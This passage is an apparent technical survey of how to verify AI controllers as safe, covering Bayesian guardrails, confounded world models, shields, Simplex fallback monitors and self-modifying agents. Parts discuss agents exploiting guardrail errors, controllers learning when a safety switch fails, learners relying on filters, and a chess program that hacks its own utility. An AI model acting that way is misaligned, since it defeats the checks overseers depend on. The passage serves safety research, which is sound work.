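The confidence comes from a property of Bayesian updating. If the true theory starts with probability P, the chance that its probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share price that doesn't rise on average. The chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, because otherwise buying it would be profitable. The rule keeps every theory whose probability is above α, because the total it is compared with is never more than 1. So if α is less than δP, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that the true theory stays on the list and the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

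This guarantee holds at every step and for every action the guardrail might check. It assumes that the list of theories is countable, that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero, and that the guardrail calculates the probabilities exactly. A real system would have to estimate these probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

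If an environment responds to the policy, the true theory must include that response. Suppose two theories agree about how operators treated every past controller but disagree about the next one. Past data can't change their relative weights, so a sufficiently small α keeps both. Keeping both is right for safety, but the bound on a new policy stays high until somebody finds another kind of evidence.

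Even if the risk of each action is bounded, the risk can accumulate over a whole run. If a guardrail allows a 0.1 chance of harm per action, the chance of harm over 25 actions can reach 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

### What caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the most attractive actions are often the most dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so few episodes ended in an explosion but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution among their open problems.

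Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, using a different method. Their agents choose repeatedly between two options, one of which usually gives more reward. In risky worlds, that option occasionally brings a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate how likely a risky world is. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew everything, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that wrongly put the share of risky worlds at 1% had a median regret of about 610 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. The median doesn't reflect rare catastrophes, which happened to the Bayesian agent in 1.5% of those runs and to the infra-Bayesian agent in none. Even so, the infra-Bayesian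 agent gave up most of the available reward to avoid them.

People make this problem worse because it is hard to say what they won't do. If the operators might let a normal grid become strained every time the battery charges, the careful policy's risk rises to 0.01, twice the limit. If they might do anything at all, the grid could black out even with the battery switched off, so the verifier, though still correct, rejects every controller. This is a serious objection to using worst-case bounds for an AI with wide influence over people, because probably no useful policy would pass if the bounds allowed for everything they might do.

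One response is to verify the policy under narrower conditions. The operators could sign a contract to keep a minimum level of reserves, or the engineers could install a battery too small to strain the grid much. Shortening the run also helps. Over two steps, the careful policy's risk is 0.2p, so if p lies between 0.01 and 0.02, the worst case is 0.004 and the policy passes the 0.005 limit. But each new run adds risk, so a yearly limit on blackouts would have to allow much less than 0.005 per run.

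Another reply is to monitor the assumptions while the AI is running. Engineers can measure the level of reserves directly. If physical tests show that p stays below 0.0125 whenever reserves are above a certain floor, the verifier can use that figure as long as measured reserves stay above the floor. Monitoring p by counting blackouts would be a mistake because it would take much longer. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.0139, engineers would need about 215 discharges on a strained grid without a blackout, and even if p were really 0.01, they would see such a streak only about 12% of the time.

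The system then needs a response for when the assumption fails, such as switching to a simpler fallback controller with its own safety proof. Suppose the careful policy's blackout risk is at most 0.0045 while reserves are adequate. If reserves fall below the floor in at most 2% of runs, and the blackout risk in those runs is at most 0.02 with the fallback, those runs add at most 0.0004. The total risk is then at most 0.0049, which is within the limit. Without the monitor and the fallback, the set would have to include whatever the main controller might cause on a grid with low reserves.

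The 2% figure is also an assumption about how people behave, and it may depend on the design. Operators who know that a fallback will step in might let reserves run low more often. If they did so in 10% of runs, the total risk would be 0.0065, and the system would fail to meet the 0.005 limit. The set of responses therefore has to cover how people react to the monitor and the fallback as well as to the policy. If nobody can limit how often reserves run low, the fallback has to keep the risk within 0.005 in those runs too.

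## Whether a learned model gives the effects of the policy's actions

So far, every verdict on the battery has relied on probabilities, or ranges of them, that somebody supplied. For a larger system, engineers would probably train a model on records of how people and earlier controllers ran it. Such a model can take actions as inputs and still be wrong about their effects, because the records show what happened when particular operators acted for their own reasons.

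### An operator who knew more than the log

Suppose the grid has hidden trouble, such as an overheating power line, 20% of the time. The operator hears about it by phone and discharges the battery during trouble and charges it the rest of the time. During trouble, the risk of a blackout is 0.04 if the battery discharges and 0.20 if it charges. Without trouble there is no risk. The log records actions and blackouts but not the phone calls.

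Every discharge in the log happened during trouble, so a blackout followed 4% of them. Every charge happened on a healthy grid, so no blackout followed any. But a new controller that never hears the phone calls faces trouble 20% of the time, whatever it does:

P(blackout | do(discharge)) = 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008

P(blackout | do(charge)) = 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

Charging looks perfectly safe in the log, but it is five times as dangerous as discharging. If the specification allowed a risk of 0.01, a verifier using a model trained on this log would wrongly approve a controller that always charges and wrongly reject one that always discharges. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the log's figures correctly describe what happened when the operator was in control.

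Statisticians call the hidden trouble a confounder, because it influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that when there is a confounder, the recorded variables generally don't determine an action's effect without added assumptions or outside information. They do limit what the effect could be. The operator charged 80% of the time, with no blackouts, and the log contains no evidence about what charging would have done the other 20% of the time, so the true risk of charging lies between 0 and 0.20. By the same reasoning, the risk of discharging lies between 0.008 and 0.808. A worst-case calculation could use these ranges, but they are too wide to show which action is safer.

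### When a log is enough

If the operator had tossed a coin to choose each action, trouble would have been equally common after both, and the log would show the correct risks of 0.04 after charging and 0.008 after discharging. Occasional coin tosses help much less unless the log marks them. If the operator tosses a coin 10% of the time and doesn't record when, the log shows a risk of about 0.003 after charging and 0.033 after discharging, which is still the wrong order.

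The other remedy is to record what the operator knew. Engineers could then estimate the risks with and without trouble separately and weight them by 0.2 and 0.8. But in the original example, even a complete record would not be enough, because the operator never charged during trouble, so the log has no cases from which to estimate the 0.20 risk of doing so.

A log must therefore include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and it must contain every action of interest in every relevant situation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that either condition can fail while the other holds. The unmarked coin tosses fail only the first condition, and the complete record of an operator who never deviates fails only the second. The paper also constructs a set of possible worlds. Any method limited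 to the log must choose badly in at least one of them, but a single informative experiment is enough to choose correctly in all of them.

A model can learn the right effects despite hidden facts if those facts did not influence the actions. *WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, proves that a model fitted to the log gives the right one-step effects even when part of the state is hidden, provided that the recorded history accounts for how the robot chose its actions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) compares a log from an autopilot, which steers a boat using the same camera as the model and some random variation, with a log from a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. Only the autopilot's log is usable, because the hidden current influenced the skipper's steering. A verifier can tell from the data that some actions are missing, but cannot confirm that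 nothing hidden influenced the rest, and so also needs evidence about how the data were collected.

According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots meet the first condition. Recordings of people steering robots by remote control are less certain to meet it, because a person standing next to the robot may see things that its camera doesn't record.

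Some models don't receive recorded actions, because most video doesn't include them. Instead, researchers train a network to infer a code for whatever changed between two frames and use that code as the action. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) shows that this code can capture the scene's background or the camera's movement as well as what the robot did, because it only has to help predict the next frame. The model's action input then contains information that no real action could control.

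Specifications about what would have happened otherwise, like the sample one from Safeguarded AI, require knowing more than the effects of actions. If a blackout follows a discharge, there must have been trouble, so the chance that charging would also have caused a blackout is 0.20 rather than 0.04 (assuming that the remaining randomness is independent). *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. A direct prediction infers the state of the world from the history before the action, while a judgment about what would have happened otherwise must also use what happened after it.

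### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

Confounding does more damage when a model trained on an expert's log also chooses the actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item from all the earlier ones, as language models do with text. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

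Now the model has to choose without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, in line with its training, and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Similarly, a sequence model trained on the grid operator's log would charge 80% of the time and, after each charge, predict that no blackout could follow.

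The error can build up over several steps. In another of their examples, an expert chooses repeatedly among five options, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best option gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each option a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it picks option 3 and gets no reward. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the choice raises option 3's probability of being the best to 60%, and the failure then lowers it only to 33%, which is still higher than the initial 20%. If it updates only on the failure, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%.

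Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty rounds. The model that treated its own choices as evidence got stuck on a wrong option in two runs. The model that treated them as interventions tried more options, and by the end of each run it mostly chose the best one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a trading example of the same failure. An expert buys only when the price is about to rise, and a model that imitates the expert without seeing the signs of a rise predicts a profit whenever it buys.

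The remedy has its root in the Bayesian control rule, which Ortega and Braun (2009) derived in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They imagine a designer who has a suitable controller for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. The designer wants one agent that behaves as much as possible like the right controller, where relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, gives the distance between them. If the agent's actions count as ordinary data, the solution is a mixture of the controllers that updates on its own actions. If past actions count as interventions, the weight of environment m is instead proportional to

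P(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

The formula does not include the probability that m's controller would choose those actions. The agent acts by drawing an environment at random according to these weights and doing what that environment's controller would do.

Ortega and Braun explain the missing factor with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more data. She would never add the simulated data to the real data, because the simulated data only reflect what the model already contains. But if she gives the simulated data to the source of the real data and the source responds, she can learn from the response.

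*Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the rule's aim as "to predict the observations (effect) given actions (causes)", which is also what an action-conditioned world model does. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) notes that the rule solves a different problem from maximizing expected reward. Because the policy already chooses the actions, a verifier needs only the rule's way of updating, applied to every action in the history. If its model treats the controller's earlier charges as evidence of a healthy grid, the estimates for all later steps will be too low.

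Training a model to update in this way is difficult. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose an action, then having an expert who knows the hidden facts reveal what they would have done. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the history. This requires an expert who can respond during training. If only a log of the expert's behavior is available, the model may choose an action the expert didn't take, and the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the chosen action doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues consider this an open problem that more data would not fix, although the error is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts.

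### Actions that are rare in the data

A model can also be wrong about the effects of actions when nothing is hidden. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can come to ignore actions. If the people or programs in the data nearly always do the same thing in some situation, a model can predict well there without using its action input. It has then learned what usually happens next under the policy that produced the data.

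In a simulated task called Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target, so recordings that start far from the block nearly always show the agent moving towards it. Models trained on these recordings do badly on Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block, although the recordings cover each position and each movement separately. Nam and colleagues built eight such variants of four common tasks. To rule out problems with vision, they also tested models that received the true positions of objects instead of images. These models could still plan well when the agent moved freely, but in tasks that involved touching objects, their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times as large as on the original tasks.

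Nam and colleagues also changed the action given to a model while keeping the situation fixed, and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed least where the experts' behavior was most uniform. A verifier could run this test without collecting new data. However, a small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions do make little difference.

Errors about rare actions become more dangerous when somebody optimises a policy inside the model. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a true risk of 0.01, but the model gives 1% of them a risk of 0.001. A policy picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of those, but an optimiser that picks the policy with the lowest predicted risk will almost certainly choose one. This can happen even if the model's average error over all the policies is small and nobody is trying to deceive the verifier.

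### What current models can do

Two action-conditioned models from 2025 illustrate different designs. The first, V-JEPA 2-AC (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025), predicts a compressed description of the next video frame instead of the pixels. Its developers first trained a network on internet video without action labels, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The robot tries out many action sequences in the model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, takes the first action in that sequence and plans again.

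The planner considers only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones are rare in the training data. This makes it less likely to choose actions that look good only because of the model's errors, but a verifier can't assume that a policy it is given has the same limit. A verifier also needs actions to be commands, as with the restarting battery controller. V-JEPA 2-AC's training data instead give each action as the change in the gripper's position between two frames. If the arm hit an obstacle, the recorded action would be the actual movement, not the one the controller commanded.

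The second is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, and training entirely inside the model then improved its policy. The same network predicts the game and chooses the actions, but the part that predicts the game doesn't receive the agent's task as input, so the task can affect a prediction only through the actions. This design builds in part of the screening-off condition. It doesn't remove confounding by things the human players knew, because the actions can still carry that information.

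Human players tested Dreamer 4 by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14. In an earlier model, Oasis, they completed five. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures the player had never built, apparently predicting what players usually do next instead of what this player's actions would cause. Dreamer 4 also needed few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 hours of its video, it achieved 85% of the improvement in picture accuracy that the full set of actions gave. When the recorded actions came only from the game's ordinary world, it still achieved 76% in two other worlds that look very different. This is encouraging evidence about unfamiliar scenes, but weaker evidence about actions that human players would avoid, because the test used actions they had chosen.

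RoboJEPA, a larger successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, comes from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*.

| Model | Parameters | Training data with actions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | About 300 million in the predictor | Under 62 hours | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2 billion | 2,541 hours | Agent found diamonds in 0.7% of Minecraft games |
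| RoboJEPA | 8 billion in the predictor | 6,692 hours, from 12 kinds of robot | Grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, picked and placed them in 27% |

The robot results are not directly comparable, because V-JEPA 2-AC received pictures of intermediate steps and RoboJEPA received only a picture of the final goal. Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA's prediction error falls predictably as computing power increases. A curve they fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the error at 4 and 8 billion. But they measured this error on recorded action sequences, so it doesn't directly show whether the model correctly predicts the effects of other actions. Planning is a better test because it compares alternative actions, and planning performance also improved with scale.

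Theory gives some reason to expect models of this kind to learn real mechanisms if the actions are varied enough. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that an idealised version of such a model can recover d separate variables behind the images if at least 2d + 1 actions change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. The proof assumes that the actions come from outside the system, but the telephoning operator's actions do not.

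For a verifier, the most relevant experiments run several policies in a model and compare their success rates with those in the real world or a trusted simulator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes this agreement its main measure, especially whether the model ranks policies correctly. The best models now rank policies quite well. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions with a simulator for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training on the scene's state as well as its appearance raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. Results on real robots with many different policies are weaker. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.53 for seven policies.

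A safety specification also needs accurate risk estimates, because a model that halved every risk would rank policies correctly but still approve one nearly twice as dangerous as the limit allows. In some tests, existing models make tasks look too easy. The baseline in *DreamTrue* showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) predicted better results for policies than they achieved in reality. *DreamTrue*'s improved training removed nearly all the average bias, but its predicted success rates were still wrong by 7 percentage points on average, which is 14 times the battery's risk limit of 0.005.

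A model can also have a low average error and still fail to predict rare events. In the test with seven policies, a general video model called Cosmos-Predict2.5 reproduced none of the real successes, yet its predicted success rates were wrong by less than 8 points because the robots seldom succeeded. A model that never predicted a blackout would be wrong by only 0.0036 about the careful battery policy. RoboJEPA is also limited for this purpose because it predicts a single next state and gives no probabilities.

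### How much error a verifier can tolerate

The earlier allowance of nε for model error also holds if ε is the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step, for any history and action. This follows from a standard result called the simulation lemma. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) gives the original version, by Kearns and Singh, for an agent that collects rewards indefinitely and gives each later step γ times the weight of the one before. With rewards of at most R, the error in the expected total is at most

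2γRε / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 this is 19,800Rε, so keeping the error below 1% of the greatest possible total requires ε below about 0.00005. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use the whole history. A better proof is unlikely to help, because the error really does grow with the length of the run, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes.

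A limit on the model's error that covers every situation and action still applies when a policy is optimised using the model. *CyberWorld* (2026) proves that the best policy according to the model falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the lemma's bound. A low average error on the training log does not guarantee this. Suppose the average error on the log is 0.0001 per step, well within the 0.0004 that the careful policy can tolerate. If all of it comes from charging when the grid is strained, which happened in one step out of a thousand, the average error in those steps is 0.1. A policy that charges when the grid is strained in half its steps then has an average error of 0.05 per step, 500 times the figure from the log.

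Testing on more of the same log can't detect confounding. In the example of the telephoning operator, a model that predicts no blackouts after charging is right on every new page of the log, but it underestimates the probability of a blackout when the new controller charges by 0.04. Engineers have to measure the error in trials where something unrelated to the hidden trouble, such as a coin flip, decides the action. A hundred randomised charges would have a 98% chance of causing at least one blackout. That would expose the mistake, but the risk is a good reason to run the trials on a small isolated grid. Tight limits require far more trials. To show with 95% confidence that an outcome the model rules out has a probability below 0.0003, engineers would need about 10,000 trials without that outcome for each combination of situation and action.

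Nobody could test every combination this thoroughly, but a verifier can restrict its claim to those that somebody has tested. If the model's error is at most ε there, then

real risk ≤ risk in the model + nε + probability of leaving the tested combinations.

The verifier can calculate the last term in the model by treating the first untested action as a blackout. For the careful policy over three steps with ε = 0.0003, the first two terms add up to 0.0036 + 0.0009 = 0.0045, which leaves 0.0005 for untested actions. If nobody has tested charging on a strained grid, a policy that does it 0.1% of the time adds about 0.0004 and still passes. One that does it 1% of the time adds 0.0036 and fails, even though the original table would have allowed it.

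## When safety depends on the policy's own future actions

Even a world model with no errors may not be enough to determine whether a single action is safe. Charging the battery on a normal grid cannot cause a blackout at the next step, but it may strain the grid, and the danger then depends on what the controller does next. With the same first charge, the three-step risk is 0.0036 if the controller always discharges on a strained grid and 0.036 if it always charges.

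### Filling in the later actions

The risk of taking action a after history h is

risk(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × (risk from then on, if o follows),

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o. The world model supplies the first factor. The second has no value until somebody specifies how the controller will act later. A verifier can assume the safest later actions, assume the most dangerous ones, or run the actual policy.

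| Later actions | Risk of charging now | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The safest available | 0.0036 | Something must make the controller take them |
| The most dangerous available | 0.036 | Nothing about the controller |
| Those of the actual policy | Between 0.0036 and 0.036 | The policy must stay as it was when verified |

If a controller always charges, a check that assumes the safest later actions would estimate the risk of the first charge at a tenth of its real value and approve it. Assuming the worst later actions never understates the risk, but the check would then reject almost every action. For example, it wouldn't let a self-driving car pull out, because the car could swerve into a wall a second later.

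Running the policy's code gives the right figure without a forecast. Self-AIXI instead uses a learned forecast of its own policy for this step. But a guardrail that receives only the proposed action doesn't have the code to run, and the figure goes out of date when the policy changes.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar choice, in an example that Holly Goldman introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. A graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Professor Procrastinate agrees to review the paper and does so, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes the review, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agreed to, she wouldn't do it.

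The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main answers. Possibilists judge an act by the best course of action it could be part of, so they think she should agree. Actualists judge it by what she would actually do afterwards, so they think she should decline.

Both views have uncomfortable implications. Possibilists must say that she ought to agree to write the review, however terrible the consequences would be when she didn't write it. Actualists must say that a murderer who would kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody.

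Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think the professor ought to decline and also ought to agree and write the review. The first answer comes from comparing agreeing with declining, and the second from comparing whole courses of action. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they say that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". She can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that she can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the review, she would have no duty to decline, because that duty depends on its being true that she wouldn't write it.

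Most of this literature assumes that there is a definite fact about what an agent would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for an open future, where there may be no such fact. If the policy randomises, a verifier can handle this case easily by using the probability of each later action.

A verifier's position is closest to that of a friend advising the professor. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts that a friend should give whatever advice leads to the best result, even if the advice is false. Actualism's most awkward feature is that it seems to excuse people because of their bad habits. That doesn't matter here, because we don't excuse the controller by expecting it to charge. A verifier that knows the policy should use what the policy would do.

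Engineers can also arrange a backup, an option the professor's friend lacks. Suppose a colleague promises to write the review if the professor's hasn't arrived by Friday. Agreeing is then safe for the student whether or not the professor procrastinates, so nobody has to predict whether she will.

### Staying inside a safe set

Control engineers provide this kind of assurance with invariant sets, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats as the central idea behind safety. A set of safe states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, at least one action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the surroundings do. A filter between the controller and the world passes an action only if every response the model allows keeps the next state in the set. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

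The proof is by induction. The system starts in the set. If it is in the set at some step, an acceptable action exists by definition, and the filter ensures that the system takes one, so the system is still in the set at the next step. It therefore stays in the set at every later step. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it also holds for a controller that randomises, keeps learning or cannot be predicted.

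The backward calculation described earlier for safety games produces the largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy based on the current state can guarantee safety forever from outside this set, and that any such policy is unsafe if it sometimes takes an action the filter would block. The filter therefore excludes no policy that could meet the same standard without it.

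*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a filter a shield. One of its examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres in that time and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could drain 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield also forbids closing it below 4 litres.

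Computing this shield took less than a second. In a simulated driving task, a learner without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, a shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without reducing the score. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might do.

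### Limiting risk when no state is perfectly safe

The battery, which loses the strict safety game from the start, has no invariant set. A filter can limit the risk instead. Let V be the risk over the remaining steps if the careful policy takes over now. On a normal grid, V is 0.0036 with three steps left and 0.002 with two. On a strained grid, it is 0.01 with one or two steps left, and after a blackout it is 1. The filter passes an action only if

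average V after the action ≤ V now.

V can't rise on average, so the probability of a blackout is at most the starting value of 0.0036, whatever controller is installed. Charging a strained grid would raise V to an average of at least 0.10, so the filter discharges instead. The table is so small that only the careful policy's action ever passes the filter. A system with more options would leave the controller more freedom.

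A simpler filter might compare the risk of each new action with the limit of 0.005. It would approve the first charge, which has a risk of 0.0036. If the grid was then strained, the filter could not approve any action, because discharging has a risk of 0.01 and charging has a higher risk.

### Plans that can always continue

This simpler filter lacks a property that engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The property matters most in predictive control, where a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again.

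Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and its planner looks one second ahead. With a cliff 50 metres away, driving on looks acceptable to the planner because the car will still be 30 metres from the edge after one second, but by then it can't stop in time.

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in an invariant set, such as the states from which the car can still stop. The planner then has to brake at 50 metres. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the inductive argument for this approach. After the planner takes the first action, the rest of the old plan is still available, and adding an action that stays in the invariant set makes it a complete plan for the next step. If disturbances can push the system away from its predicted state, the plan has to work under all of those disturbances.

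Predictive safety filters apply the same test to actions that another controller proposes. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, they don't need a large invariant set computed in advance, because they plan a route back to a small one. The guarantee can lapse if the car's sensors detect a new obstacle where the plan ends. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore claims safety only over a limited period, based on what the sensors have detected so far.

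### A fallback controller

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted main controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends the design to controllers that use large general-purpose AI models. It points out that the fallback only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and doesn't have to do the main controller's job.

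A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, would keep the system safe from then on. The monitor allows the main controller's action only if every state it could lead to is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable by definition. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore reaches only recoverable states.

For this proof to hold, the switch must check each action before it takes effect and hand control to the fallback if the main controller or the check is late, and the AI must be unable to bypass the switch. The fallback must work from every state the monitor counts as recoverable, using whatever power and sensors are left, for as long as needed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers know the recoverable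 region. If their estimate is too small, the monitor intervenes needlessly, and if it is too large, the monitor may act too late.

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pole balanced at the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network was the main controller, and the fallback was a simple linear rule. They estimated the recoverable region as the states x with

xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix chosen to make the region as large as possible. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated this quantity. It switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. When a push disturbed the pole, the network made it less stable, the fallback steadied it, and the network resumed.

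This monitor checked the current state instead of the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore carry the pole beyond recovery, and that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was short (the network's slowest reply took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available) and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments.

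A switch that sometimes fails may still be good enough for the battery. If it lets through a fraction f of the charges it should block, a controller that always charges is as risky as the earlier policy that charges with probability f when the grid is strained. It therefore stays within the limit if f is below about 0.043. But engineers who measured f with one controller could not rely on that figure for a different controller that had learned when the switch fails.

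### The cost of always being able to escape

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters in simulation. In one task, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to drive into a side pocket and wait. In another, a car followed a clear motorway lane with another vehicle beside it, and the fallback was to change lanes. The table shows how often each filter left the main controller's command unchanged, averaged over five trials.

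| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback would still work after one more step of the main policy. The backup control barrier function adjusts each command to keep the fallback usable. Both methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. A third method, gatekeeper (unrelated to the gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI), checks whether the robot could follow the main policy for some part of the next ten seconds and then switch safely to the fallback. This let the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then leave the pocket.

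The extra freedom comes from simulating the main policy, so gatekeeper again depends on the policy's future actions. Once it finds a safe switching time, it can let the policy run for several steps without searching again. If the policy changed during those steps, the simulation would no longer match the policy being run. A filter that checks each action just before the policy takes it avoids this dependence but interrupts useful work more often.

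### Retraining and self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a standard learning algorithm follows one fixed policy even as it learns, if the history includes everything it learns from. A verifier could in principle check the learning rule itself, but the check would have to cover everything the controller might learn.

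A controller retrained on other data is a new policy, so the old verdict doesn't apply to it. Suppose retraining for profit makes the careful controller charge 10% of the time when the grid is strained. Its risk rises from 0.0036 to about 0.0068, which is over the limit. Engineers can verify each new version, or they can rely on a filter whose safety proof doesn't depend on the policy. The Simplex architecture suits the second approach because, as Nesti and colleagues note, it was originally designed for testing new controllers safely and updating controllers on running systems.

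The filter has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a learner may receive a good reward for an unsafe choice because the filter replaced it with a safe one. The learner then has no reason to stop making that choice and may be dangerous without the filter.

An AI with access to its own files could also rewrite its policy. Everitt and colleagues model this by making each action a pair, consisting of something the agent does to the world and the policy it will use next. The probability of a run becomes

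π₁(a₁, π₂ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π₂(a₂, π₃ | h₂) × P(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

The world model still takes only actions as inputs. A verifier that used π₁ throughout would be wrong from the first rewrite onwards.

Everitt and colleagues describe an "ignorant" agent that makes the same mistake. It expects to keep following its current policy whatever it writes to its files, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, so its best move is to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum forever, after which it no longer needs to win. A "realistic" agent foresees how a rewrite would change its behavior and judges the result by its present goals.

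Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goals in the situations that arise. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that rewrite themselves only when they gain from it. The newer theorem also covers agents free to rewrite themselves when it makes no difference to their goals.

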